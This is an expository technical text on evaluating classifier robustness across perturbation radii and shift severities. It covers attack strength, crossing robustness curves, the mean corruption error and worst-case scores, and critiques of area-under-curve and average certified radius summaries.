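Suppose the distances for five pictures are 0, 1, 3, 3 and 6, where 0 means the classifier was wrong before any change. Accuracy is then 80% at radius 0, 60% at radius 2 and 20% at radius 4.

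With either method, a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. The errors it finds are real, but it may miss others, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value for the examples tested.

The number of search steps can greatly change a model's measured robustness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image networks at one radius with PGD searches of 10 and 200 steps. Of the images ViT-B/16 originally classified correctly, it still classified 60.1% correctly after the 10-step search but only 8.4% after the 200-step search. For DINO ViT-S/16, the figure fell by just 2 percentage points.

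Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points, and their scores on the short search did not predict which ones would. The rank correlation between that score and the later loss was −0.006. A better predictor was how much more damage ten steps did than one step, relative to a straight-line estimate of the possible damage, which had a correlation of 0.81 with the loss. If the researchers had been able to run the long search on only 11 networks, choosing them by this measure would have found 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Choosing by short-search score would have found 5, about as many as choosing at random. Such shortcuts are useful because the long search took 41 GPU-hours and the short one about 2.

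Two models' curves can appear to cross only because the search works well on one model and badly on the other. Comparisons between search methods also depend on the radius. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that a search may do well at one radius and poorly at another.

More searching can only lower a measured curve, as long as the evaluator keeps the errors already found. Scionis and colleagues therefore save effort by giving a new model a small search and comparing its curve with that of an established model after a search three times as large. If the new model's curve is already lower everywhere, more searching can't raise it. But the established model's curve is also only an upper limit, so concluding that the new model is worse depends on the larger search having found nearly all the established model's errors.

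### Five classifiers at three radii

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compares five small networks trained on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training. Another had *adversarial training*, which searches for harmful changes to the training pictures and trains the network on the altered pictures. A third had *robust-loss training*, which reduces a mathematical upper limit on the worst-case penalty. The other two had *margin training*, which pushes the boundaries between classes away from the training examples; one combined it with adversarial training, and the other applied it to several distances at once. The table gives each network's percentage robust error under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where lower is better.

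| Training method | Radius 1/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 99 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 38 | 68 | 92 |
| Robust loss | 43 | 57 | 73 |
| Margin and adversarial | 42 | 63 | 84 |
| Margin, several distances | 54 | 74 | 91 |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255, the third best at 4/255, and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. It leads robust-loss training by 5 points at 1/255, but trails it by 11 points at 4/255 and by 19 at 8/255. If the two methods' curves were straight between 1/255 and 4/255, they would cross at about 2/255.

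These differences are too large to be sampling error, because CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and each figure has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. But the table covers only one trained network per method. Risse and colleagues also used PGD with standard settings, so the true error rates could be higher.

All three radii are within the range researchers normally use for CIFAR-10. Researchers who tested only at 1/255 would recommend adversarial training, while those who tested only at 8/255 would recommend robust-loss training. Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers on this kind of robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single radius, five at a few radii, and five over a wide range. Three of those last five analysed a method that produces a radius for each example anyway.

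### Trading places at any set of radii

Risse and colleagues also proved that testing at several radii doesn't remove the problem. For any two finite sets of radii with none in common, there are two classifiers and a data distribution for which one classifier has the lower robust error at every radius in the first set, and the other has the lower robust error at every radius in the second.

Their construction needs only examples on a line, with class 0 to the left of a wide empty gap and class 1 to the right. Classifier A puts its boundary at the left edge of the gap and classifier B at the right edge, so both classify every example correctly at radius zero. Small changes can push class 0 examples over A's boundary and class 1 examples over B's, but they can't push any example across the gap to the other boundary. Each classifier's curve therefore depends on a different class, so whoever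 designs the data can shape the two curves separately.

Model A can win at radii 1 and 3 while model B wins at radii 2 and 4. This happens if 10% of the examples lie 0.5 to the right of B's boundary and 20% lie 2.5 to the right of it, while 20% lie 1.5 to the left of A's boundary and 20% lie 3.5 to the left of it. The remaining 30% lie far from both boundaries.

| Radius | Robust error of A | Robust error of B |
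|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 40% | 30% |

A designer can always add more examples between two tested radii, so the pattern can continue indefinitely. The proof shows only that results at some radii can't guarantee the models' order at the others. It doesn't imply that real classifiers often alternate like this.

Changing the distance measure can also create or remove a crossing. A linear classifier labels an input by the sign of $w\cdot x + b$, so an example's $\ell_2$ distance from the boundary is $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_2$ and its $\ell_\infty$ distance is $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_1$. Göpfert and colleagues showed that switching between the two stretches or squeezes the curve without changing its shape. The amount of stretching differs between classifiers: with $w=(1,0)$ the two distances are equal, while with $w=(1,1)$ the $\ell_\infty$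 distance is shorter by a factor of 1.41. Two curves that stretch by different amounts may cross under one distance and not the other. Curves for non-linear classifiers can change shape as well.

### Graded shifts

In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of random noise to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with level 1 noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed for shifted data. For each method, they took the three networks out of 20 that scored highest at level 4, then tested them at levels 5 and 6. These are some of the average accuracies.

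| Network and method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

The small network with ordinary training lost 30 points when the noise increased by one level. ResNet-50, which is about 70 times larger, lost 13 points at level 5 and another 29 at level 6, so its extra size mostly delayed the steep drop.

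Level-4 scores also poorly predict how methods will compare at the next levels. On ResNet-50, spectral decoupling, which discourages extreme outputs, was only 0.4 points ahead of ordinary training at level 4 but 22 points ahead at level 6. On the small network, Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures, was slightly behind CAD at level 4 but 11 points ahead at level 6. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because each score averages three networks, which sometimes differed widely. The networks were also chosen by their level-4 scores, which favours level 4, so other networks might lose less at higher levels.

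Li and colleagues mapped which parts of the digits most affected the networks' answers. A network with ordinary training relied on small local details, which noise easily destroys, while one trained with CAD relied more on the overall shape. The researchers checked only a few pictures, but the explanation fits the sudden drops, because details can remain useful up to some level of noise and then fail together.

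Training on a strong shift doesn't always protect against a mild one either. Adding very noisy digits to the training data helped at all the milder noise levels, but training on digits with the largest rotations could reduce accuracy on those with the smallest. For CIFAR-10 pictures altered to look poorly lit, adding moderately dark pictures helped at milder levels, but adding the darkest ones reduced accuracy even on unaltered pictures.

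The curves of pretrained models can also cross those of models trained from scratch. CLIP with a newly trained last layer did about as well on clean digits as a network trained only on digits, but it was more than 40 points behind at noise level 1. Pretrained models were slightly worse on digits with small or moderate rotations but much better on digits with large ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained many rotated objects and very little noise of this kind.

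Language models show similar differences when severity is the number of reasoning steps. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic word problems with one to five steps and tested them on problems with up to 18. The versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters scored 98% and 100% on three-step problems, but 27% and 87% on problems with 11 or more steps. Longer problems are harder in themselves, so these drops aren't purely effects of the shift.

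With more realistic pictures, the ranking of models changes with severity under some shifts but not others. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to apply 14 shifts, such as snow or a cartoon style, at five severities, and tested more than 40 classifiers. The classifier ViT went from the best of the compared designs to one of the worse ones as pictures became more like paintings, but the ranking stayed the same as they became more like cartoons.

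Dünkel and colleagues also recorded each picture's *failure point*, the lowest severity at which a classifier misclassified it. Failures under snow built up gradually, but many failures under the cartoon style came at the same severity. One possible reason is that ImageNet has a "comic book" category, which classifiers may choose once a picture looks enough like a drawing. The researchers filtered out pictures that no longer seemed to show the right category, and when people checked the remaining pictures, only about 1% didn't show it.

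### How far the rankings of 30 defences move

Scionis and colleagues measured how much the choice of radius affects published rankings. They collected 30 *defences* (classifiers trained to withstand worst-case changes), 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They ranked them at ten radii using AutoAttack, a standard set of four searches. With $\ell_2$ distance on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. With $\ell_\infty$ distance on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

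These results seem to conflict with another of their findings. Public rankings use a reference radius, which for $\ell_\infty$ is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. At larger radii, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of defences change order under $\ell_\infty$. But if ten defences each move by two places, at least ten pairs must change order, because swapping two neighbours moves each by only one place.

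They don't explain the difference, but most of the other reversals probably happened below the reference radius. Nine of the ten radii came from percentiles of the distances at which the defences failed, and many defences fail on a large share of pictures before the reference radius.

Near-ties probably account for some of the changes in rank too. At 4/255, the top three ImageNet defences scored 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0% on 1,000 images, each with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so their order could easily change by chance from one radius to the next. On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ distance, the defences in eighth and thirteenth place at the reference radius were only 3 points apart, so even a move of five places can reflect a small change in accuracy.

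Some reversals are much too large for that explanation. At the $\ell_2$ reference radius of 0.5, a defence trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes scored 71.1% and one trained against three kinds of change scored 58.9%, but the second was ahead at larger radii. Such crossings may be rarer under $\ell_\infty$ because most of the defences, including all ten for ImageNet, were trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, which could give their curves similar shapes.

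The choice of distance can matter even more than the radius. One CIFAR-10 defence trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes scored 66.5% at the $\ell_\infty$ reference radius and 9.1% at the $\ell_1$ one. Another, trained against $\ell_1$ changes, scored 35.5% at the $\ell_\infty$ radius and 52.0% at the $\ell_1$ one. The number of places a model moves in the ranking is a poor measure of how much the radius matters, so readers need the curves of accuracy against radius.

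### Making a fair comparison

Evaluators should base the distance measure and radii on the task, and record them before testing so that nobody can pick radii that favour one model. For a camera, the levels could match the noise its sensor produces at dusk and at night. For worst-case changes, the radius should be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Risse and colleagues found no stated reasons for the radii researchers normally use.

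Some radii are too large for any classifier to reach perfect robust accuracy on a given dataset. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between images with different labels and found 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. Two traffic signs 0.07 apart have a midpoint 0.035 from each, or about 9/255, and no classifier can give that midpoint both labels. Perfect robust accuracy on the traffic signs is therefore impossible beyond that radius. The corresponding limit for CIFAR-10 is about 34/255, well above the usual radius of 8/255.

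The next step is to draw the curves with error bands. For two models tested on the same items, the most useful plot is the difference between their accuracies at each radius, with its paired standard error. Each radius adds another chance of a false positive, so the bands should be wider than for a single test. With ten radii, a simple correction extends them 2.8 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. Dünkel and colleagues use a looser rule, counting two models as tied if their bands of one standard error overlap. If the two models' errors were independent and their standard errors equal, equally good models would fail to tie in about 16% of comparisons.

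An evaluator can call one model better only at radii where its curve is clearly higher. If the curves cross, the evaluator should report the radius where they do. To estimate the uncertainty of that radius, the evaluator can repeatedly resample the test items with replacement and find the crossing in each sample.

For example, MadryLab's *robustness*, a software library released in 2019, comes with results for two ImageNet networks, one adversarially trained at radius 4/255 and the other at 8/255.

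| Test radius ($\ell_\infty$) | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.4 | 47.9 | +14.5 |
| 4/255 | 33.4 | 33.0 | +0.4 |
| 8/255 | 12.7 | 19.5 | −6.8 |
| 16/255 | 1.4 | 4.8 | −3.5 |

If the scores cover all 50,000 validation pictures, the difference at 4/255 has an unpaired standard error of about 0.3 points, so it is too small to show which network is better there. The first network is clearly better on unaltered pictures, and the second is clearly better at 8/255 and 16/255. A straight line between the middle two rows puts the crossing at 4.2/255, but it could be anywhere between 0 and 8/255. Someone who tested only at 4/255 would think the networks equally good and miss the 14.5-point difference on unaltered pictures.

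### Training radius against test radius

Adversarial training has a radius of its own, which limits the changes that the search may make to the training pictures. In the notation that Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, use, it looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big],$$

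where $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\varepsilon$ is now the training radius. A training radius of zero gives ordinary training.

MadryLab trained four networks of the same type on CIFAR-10, each at a different $\ell_2$ radius, and tested each network at five radii. Each column below is one network's robustness curve, in percent accuracy, with the best score in each row in bold.

| Test radius ($\ell_2$) | Trained at 0 | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
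|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **95.3** | 92.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 |
| 0.25 | 7.3 | 81.2 | **82.3** | 75.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 62.1 | **70.1** | 68.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 40.2 | **52.6** |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | **18.1** |

Training with a larger radius lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures and raises it under large changes. At radius 0, the network trained at 1.0 is nearly 14 points less accurate than the one trained ordinarily, but at radius 1.0 it still gets more than half the pictures right, while the ordinary network scores zero.

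The best training radius isn't always the test radius. At a test radius of 0.25, the network trained at 0.5 beat the one trained at 0.25 by about a point. This result is weak because MadryLab didn't tune the training settings and expected tuning to add a few points. This objection doesn't apply to the 30-point differences further down the table.

The network trained at 0.25 has no score in bold, but the tested radii may be too far apart to show where it is best. If scores changed linearly between the first two rows, it would score highest from just above radius 0 to about 0.16. It might be the right choice for a product that faces only very small changes.

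A weak search is unlikely to explain these results. MadryLab ran PGD with both 20 and 100 steps, and the longer search lowered the adversarially trained networks' scores by at most 0.6 points. The table shows scores from the longer search.

Robust networks can also struggle with images from unfamiliar sources. Alhamoud and colleagues trained networks on images from several sources at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255. They tested the networks on those sources and on an unseen one, with and without worst-case perturbations of the same size. They used AutoAttack to find the perturbations and averaged the results over four training runs.

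| Data and training | ID, radius 0 | ID, radius 2/255 | Unseen source, radius 0 | Unseen source, radius 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture styles (PACS), ordinary | 94.7 | 1.6 | 80.2 | 0.3 |
| Picture styles (PACS), adversarial | 92.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 56.7 |
| Wildlife (TerraIncognita), ordinary | 86.7 | 0.0 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| Wildlife (TerraIncognita), adversarial | 71.6 | 52.9 | 27.5 | 4.0 |

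On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, much of the robustness carried over to an unseen style. The adversarially trained network kept about three-quarters of its accuracy when the changes were added. On wildlife photographs from an unseen location, it kept only about a seventh, compared with nearly three-quarters at familiar locations. A robustness curve drawn on ID pictures can therefore greatly overstate robustness on new ones, so an evaluator who cares about both kinds of shift needs a curve for each test set.

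### When the radius limits a whole distribution

*Distributionally robust training* uses a radius to limit how far the data distribution as a whole may move. It looks for weights that do well on the worst distribution $Q$ within radius $r$ of the training distribution $P$:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le r}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big].$$

The meaning of the radius depends on $D$, the measure of distance between distributions. If $D$ is the furthest any example moves, with its label unchanged, the formula describes adversarial training. If $D$ is the average movement, $Q$ can include a few examples that have moved a long way. Under some other measures, $Q$ can contain only existing examples at different frequencies, so rare cases can become common but no new ones can appear.

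Models A and B from the first section can illustrate a change in frequencies. A scored 95 on ID cases and 60 on shifted ones, and B scored 90 and 75. Suppose shifted cases make up 10% of the original mixture, and $Q$ may change that share by at most $r$. The worst allowed mixture has a shifted share of $0.10 + r$, so A's worst-case accuracy is $91.5 - 35r$ and B's is $88.5 - 15r$. These lines cross at $r = 0.15$, where the shifted share is 25%, the same crossing as before.

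The table of training radius against test radius also works for distributions. Suppose raising a training setting $t$ from 0 to 1 lowers accuracy on common cases, $95 - 10t^2$, and raises it on shifted ones, $60 + 20t$. If shifted cases have a share $w$, the best setting is $t = w/(1-w)$, up to a maximum of 1. Training at radius $r$ uses the best setting for the largest allowed share of shifted cases, $w = 0.10 + r$. The worst-case accuracies are as follows.

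| Test radius (largest change in share) | Trained at 0 | Trained at 0.15 | Trained at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **91.6** | 91.2 | 84.5 |
| 0.15 | 86.7 | **87.1** | 83.8 |
| 0.40 | 78.5 | 80.3 | **82.5** |

Here the best training radius always equals the test radius, because the example assumes that training finds the best possible setting. Real networks learn from limited data, which may be why the CIFAR-10 results don't follow this pattern exactly. If the mixture never changes, training at 0.15 loses less than half a point, while training at 0.40 loses 7 points.

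An evaluator can fill in such a table for a real model by measuring its accuracy on each group of cases, then calculating the worst mixture at each radius. This works only for shifts that are mixtures of groups already in the test data.

Training has the same limitation. GroupDRO, one of the methods Li and colleagues tested, trains for the worst-performing group in the training data without setting a radius. In their noise experiment, those groups were clean digits and digits with level-1 noise, and no mixture of the two contains a digit with level-6 noise. On the small network, GroupDRO scored 29.9% at level 6 and ordinary training scored 26.5%, a difference well within the variation between networks. On ResNet-50, GroupDRO scored 30.5% and ordinary training scored 54.8%.

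## Reducing a curve to one number

Anyone who publishes a ranking has to put one model first, and a buyer usually has to install one. Both find it easier to work with a single score than with a curve. Write $a(\varepsilon)$ for a model's accuracy at radius or severity $\varepsilon$. Most single scores are weighted averages of points on the curve:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, a(\varepsilon_k), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

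$S$ is the accuracy the model would have in use if a share $w_k$ of all cases had changes of size $\varepsilon_k$. Choosing the weights therefore means assuming how often each size occurs, just as any single score that combines ID and shifted accuracy implies what share of cases in use are shifted.

| Summary | Formula | Assumption about use |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at one radius | $a(\varepsilon_0)$ | Every change has size $\varepsilon_0$ |
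| Mean over five severities | $\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} a(s)$ | The five levels are equally common, and unaltered inputs never occur |
| Mean corruption error | Error under each corruption divided by a baseline model's error, then averaged | Corruptions matter more if the baseline model handles them well |
| Worst case | $\min_k a(\varepsilon_k)$ | The model meets only the condition it handles worst |
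| Area under the curve | $\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$ | All radii up to $\varepsilon_{\max}$ are equally common, and larger ones never occur |

MadryLab's two ImageNet networks, one adversarially trained at radius 4/255 and the other at 8/255, have accuracy curves that cross, and different averages of the same published accuracies favour different networks. The last two rows give the average height of each curve, with straight lines joining the tested points.

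| Average | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| The four tested radii (0, 4, 8 and 16/255) | **27.5** | 26.3 |
| The three radii above zero | 15.8 | **19.1** |
| Curve from 0 to 8/255 | **35.5** | 33.4 |
| Curve from 0 to 16/255 | 21.3 | **22.8** |

Leaving out the unaltered pictures changes the winner, and so does doubling the upper limit of the curve. The first and last rows cover the same range but give different winners because three of the four tested radii lie in its lower half, so the spacing of the radii acts as a set of weights.

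A buyer who knows how often each size of change occurs in practice can choose weights to match. If every picture is either unaltered or changed by 8/255, the network trained at 4/255 is better when more than 32% of pictures are unaltered.

### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation pictures at five severities. Some corruptions hide objects more than others do, so they divide a model's error under each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an early image network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate at severity $s$ of corruption $c$, the *mean corruption error* is

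$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Dividing by AlexNet's error weights the corruptions unequally. According to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), AlexNet's error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise, which resembles coloured salt and pepper. One percentage point of error under brightness changes therefore affects the score 1.63 times as much as one under impulse noise.

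Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by a baseline's before averaging them. They write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, which would give a plain average. But the choice of baseline can change which model scores better. Suppose model A has errors of 30% under brightness and 80% under impulse noise, while model B has 40% and 68%. B has the lower plain average, 54% against 55%. If each error is first divided by AlexNet's error on the same corruption, A has the lower average, 69.9% against 72.3%.

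"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" defines robustness to corruption as average accuracy weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world. Its mean corruption error (mCE) instead divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's and averages the ratios. This uses no measured frequencies, so it matches the definition only if AlexNet's errors happen to supply the right weights. One corruption can also dominate a result. The small network SqueezeNet scored 104.4, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, and JPEG compression alone accounts for more than half of the difference.

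The mCE also mixes robustness with general accuracy. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, much better than AlexNet, even though corruption raises the two models' error by similar amounts. Converting the published scores back into error rates shows that ResNet-50's error rises by about 37 points, from 23.9% on clean pictures to about 61% on corrupted ones, and AlexNet's rises by about 35 points, from 43.5% to about 79%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a *relative mCE*, which subtracts the clean error before dividing, and on that measure they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

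### The worst case

Robust accuracy never rises as the radius grows, so the worst case over several radii is the accuracy at the largest one. The worst case is more informative when the conditions differ in kind.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) tested forecasting models under eight sensor faults, such as drift, noise and missing readings. It averaged each model's squared error over all severities of each fault, then took the highest of the eight averages. Averaging over severities distinguishes a model that fails under mild faults from one that fails only under severe ones, even if both do equally badly at full severity. Taking the maximum prevents good results on seven faults from hiding a very poor result on the eighth.

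They also divided the worst error by the error without faults. These are some of their results for predicting how busy Californian freeways would be over the next 96 hours, with the best of the four in bold.

| Forecaster | Error without faults | Error under worst fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | **0.453** | 0.759 | 1.676 |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | **0.728** | 1.265 |
| DLinear | 0.684 | 0.806 | **1.177** |
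| Repeating the previous day | 1.270 | 1.537 | 1.210 |

A different model does best in each column. Ranking by the ratio alone would also put the crude rule of repeating the previous day ahead of both PatchTST and ModernTCN, although its error under faults is about twice theirs. Windmann and colleagues report all three quantities for this reason.

Their score still depends on an assumption about severity. They sampled severities uniformly and chose the strongest levels to make datasets comparable, without estimating how often such faults occur. The worst fault can also differ between models. On the freeway data, most of the forecasters did worst when readings were missing, but Chronos-2 did worst when sensors got stuck, so its score reflects a different fault. A developer could also halve a model's errors under the other seven faults without changing its worst-case score.

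### The area under the curve

Using the area under the curve seems to avoid choosing a radius. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compare search methods by this area, integrating up to the radius where accuracy reaches zero. A better search finds smaller harmful changes, so it leaves a smaller area under the same model's curve. They warn that the areas of different models aren't directly comparable, because the models differ in ordinary accuracy.

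The area has a simple meaning. As before, let $d_i$ be the smallest change that makes the model wrong on example $i$. The example counts as correct at every radius below $d_i$, so it contributes a strip of length $d_i$ to the area. In symbols, with $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise,

$$\int_0^\infty a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^\infty \mathbf{1}[d_i>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n d_i.$$

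The area under the whole curve equals the average smallest harmful change. In the earlier example of five pictures with distances 0, 1, 3, 3 and 6, both are 2.6.

A model with distances 0, 0, 0, 0 and 13 also has an area of 2.6, although it gets only one picture in five right. A very long distance on a few easy pictures can make up for failure on all the others, because the average distance equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by the average distance among the pictures the model gets right. This is $0.8\times 3.25$ for the first set of distances and $0.2\times 13$ for the second.

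The median distance, another common summary, is the radius at which accuracy falls to 50%. It has the opposite fault, because the rest of the curve doesn't affect it. The medians here are 3 and 0.

### Average certified radius

Randomised smoothing is a way to prove that small changes can't alter a classifier's answer. The smoothed classifier adds random noise of spread $\sigma$ to many copies of a picture, asks an ordinary classifier to label each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label wins on a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and $p_A$ is above one half, no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

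$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit. Shares of 84%, 97.7% and 99.87% give radii of about $\sigma$, $2\sigma$ and $3\sigma$. $R$ is called the *certified radius*. A search for harmful changes gives an upper limit on the smallest one, whereas a certified radius gives a lower limit.

Evaluators can't test every possible noisy copy, so they test $N$ of them and calculate a cautious lower estimate of $p_A$, which is too high with probability at most $\alpha$. If all $N$ copies get the same label, the estimate is $\alpha^{1/N}$, so testing more copies allows a larger certified radius for the same classifier. The radius also depends on the statistical method. One version compares the two most likely labels and normally divides the allowed risk of error among all the classes, which shrinks the radius when there are many. *Bridging the Theoretical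 Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) groups the unlikely classes together to divide the risk fewer ways.

The *average certified radius* (ACR) is the mean of $R$ over a test set, with wrong answers counted as zero. It became common after Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) used it in *MACER* to evaluate a new training method. They argued that two certified-accuracy curves are hard to compare unless one is higher at every radius, and noted that the ACR is the area under such a curve. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$, their network had higher certified accuracy than the best earlier one at radii of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, but lower at 0.75 (43% against 47%). Its ACR was higher (0.556 against 0.538), so they called their method better.

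### A constant classifier with a high score

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier which gives every input the same label can have an ACR as high as anyone likes. With $K$ classes, the most common one covers at least $1/K$ of the inputs. A classifier that always gives that label is right on all of them, and noise never changes its answer, so

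$$\text{ACR} \ge \frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/N}\big).$$

As $N$ grows, $\alpha^{1/N}$ approaches 1 and its probit grows without limit. The bound exceeds any target $M$ once $N > \ln\alpha\,/\ln\Phi(MK/\sigma)$. (The published proof prints this ratio upside down, but the theorem is unaffected.)

The ACR grows very slowly with the number of noisy copies. With two classes, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, an ACR of 1 takes 301 copies per input, an ACR of 2 about 218,000, and an ACR of 3 about 7 billion. Researchers normally use 100,000 copies, which limits any certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a constant classifier would then score about 0.38 at $\sigma = 1$. Sun and colleagues measured 0.534 for the simplest real training method, so a constant classifier is unlikely to win a ranking on that dataset.

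A constant classifier can score higher than a much better one when there are fewer classes. Sun and colleagues compare two such classifiers on a test set with two equally common classes, again with $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. The better classifier is right on 90% of noisy copies of every input.

| Noisy copies per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, right on 90% of noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
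| 50 | **0.565** | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | **0.756** |
| 200 | **0.913** | 0.909 |

The two classifiers swap rank twice, although neither one changes. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher, because its score keeps growing while the other's can't exceed $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$, or about 1.28.

Comparing the curves of certified accuracy would prevent this mistake. With 200 copies, the constant classifier is right on 50% of inputs at every radius up to 1.83, and the other classifier is right on 100% of them at every radius up to 0.91. The areas under the two curves are almost equal, even though the constant classifier is no better than guessing.

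### A record score from neglecting hard inputs

The probit is steep near 1, so improvements on easy inputs raise the ACR much more than improvements on hard ones. With 100,000 copies, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the certified radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An improvement that leaves $p_A$ below one half adds nothing. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes this weighting explicit by writing the ACR as an integral of the certified radius over the distribution of $p_A$.

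To find out whether this had shaped research, Sun and colleagues tried to raise the ACR deliberately. They started with *Gaussian training*, which trains a network on noisy pictures. Partway through, they discarded the pictures that the network usually misclassified under noise, which made up 42% of the training set at $\sigma = 1$. They then trained more often on the remaining pictures with large certified radii, and searched for noise that could still make the network misclassify the easy ones. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. CAT-RS is the previous record holder.

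| Training, $\sigma = 1$ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | **51.5** | 36.5 | 23.8 | 6.0 | 0.534 |
| CAT-RS | 43.2 | **37.2** | 31.0 | 19.3 | 0.815 |
| Neglecting hard pictures | 42.0 | 36.5 | **31.1** | **20.6** | **0.844** |

The new network has the highest ACR but is nearly 10 points less accurate than the Gaussian one at radius 0. The method also set ACR records at $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, but only by 0.002 and 0.003. The average over three training runs at $\sigma = 0.25$ was 0.561, below the old record of 0.562, so only the result at $\sigma = 1$ is a clear improvement. On ImageNet, the method achieved 85 to 97% of the gain that earlier methods made over Gaussian training.

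Discarding hard pictures isn't always harmful. At $\sigma = 0.25$, this step alone raised the ACR from 0.486 to 0.515 and changed accuracy at radius 0 by only 0.1 points. Most of the loss in accuracy at radius 0 came with the search for difficult noise. The gains at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress. They object to counting it as an overall improvement when a model gains accuracy at large radii but loses it at small ones.

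Researchers have often reduced a curve to one number. Sun and colleagues reviewed papers on smoothing from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that proposed a customised model and claimed a record. Seven of the ten based the claim on the average certified radius (ACR) alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

They recommend publishing the distribution of $p_A$ over the test set instead, measured with many noisy copies. One model is better than another only if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, at least as many of its inputs reach the threshold as the other model's. This ranking doesn't depend on how many copies a later user runs. The user can work out the certified accuracy for a smaller number of copies without running the model again. With 100 copies and $\alpha = 0.01$, for example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$ requires a $p_A$ of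 at least 0.81, and the new network reached that on 31.6% of inputs.

### When one number is enough

If one model's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, every average with non-negative weights puts the two models in the same order, so a single number is enough to rank them. This is true of many comparisons. If the curves cross, some weights favour the first model and others favour the second, so the ranking depends on the choice of weights.

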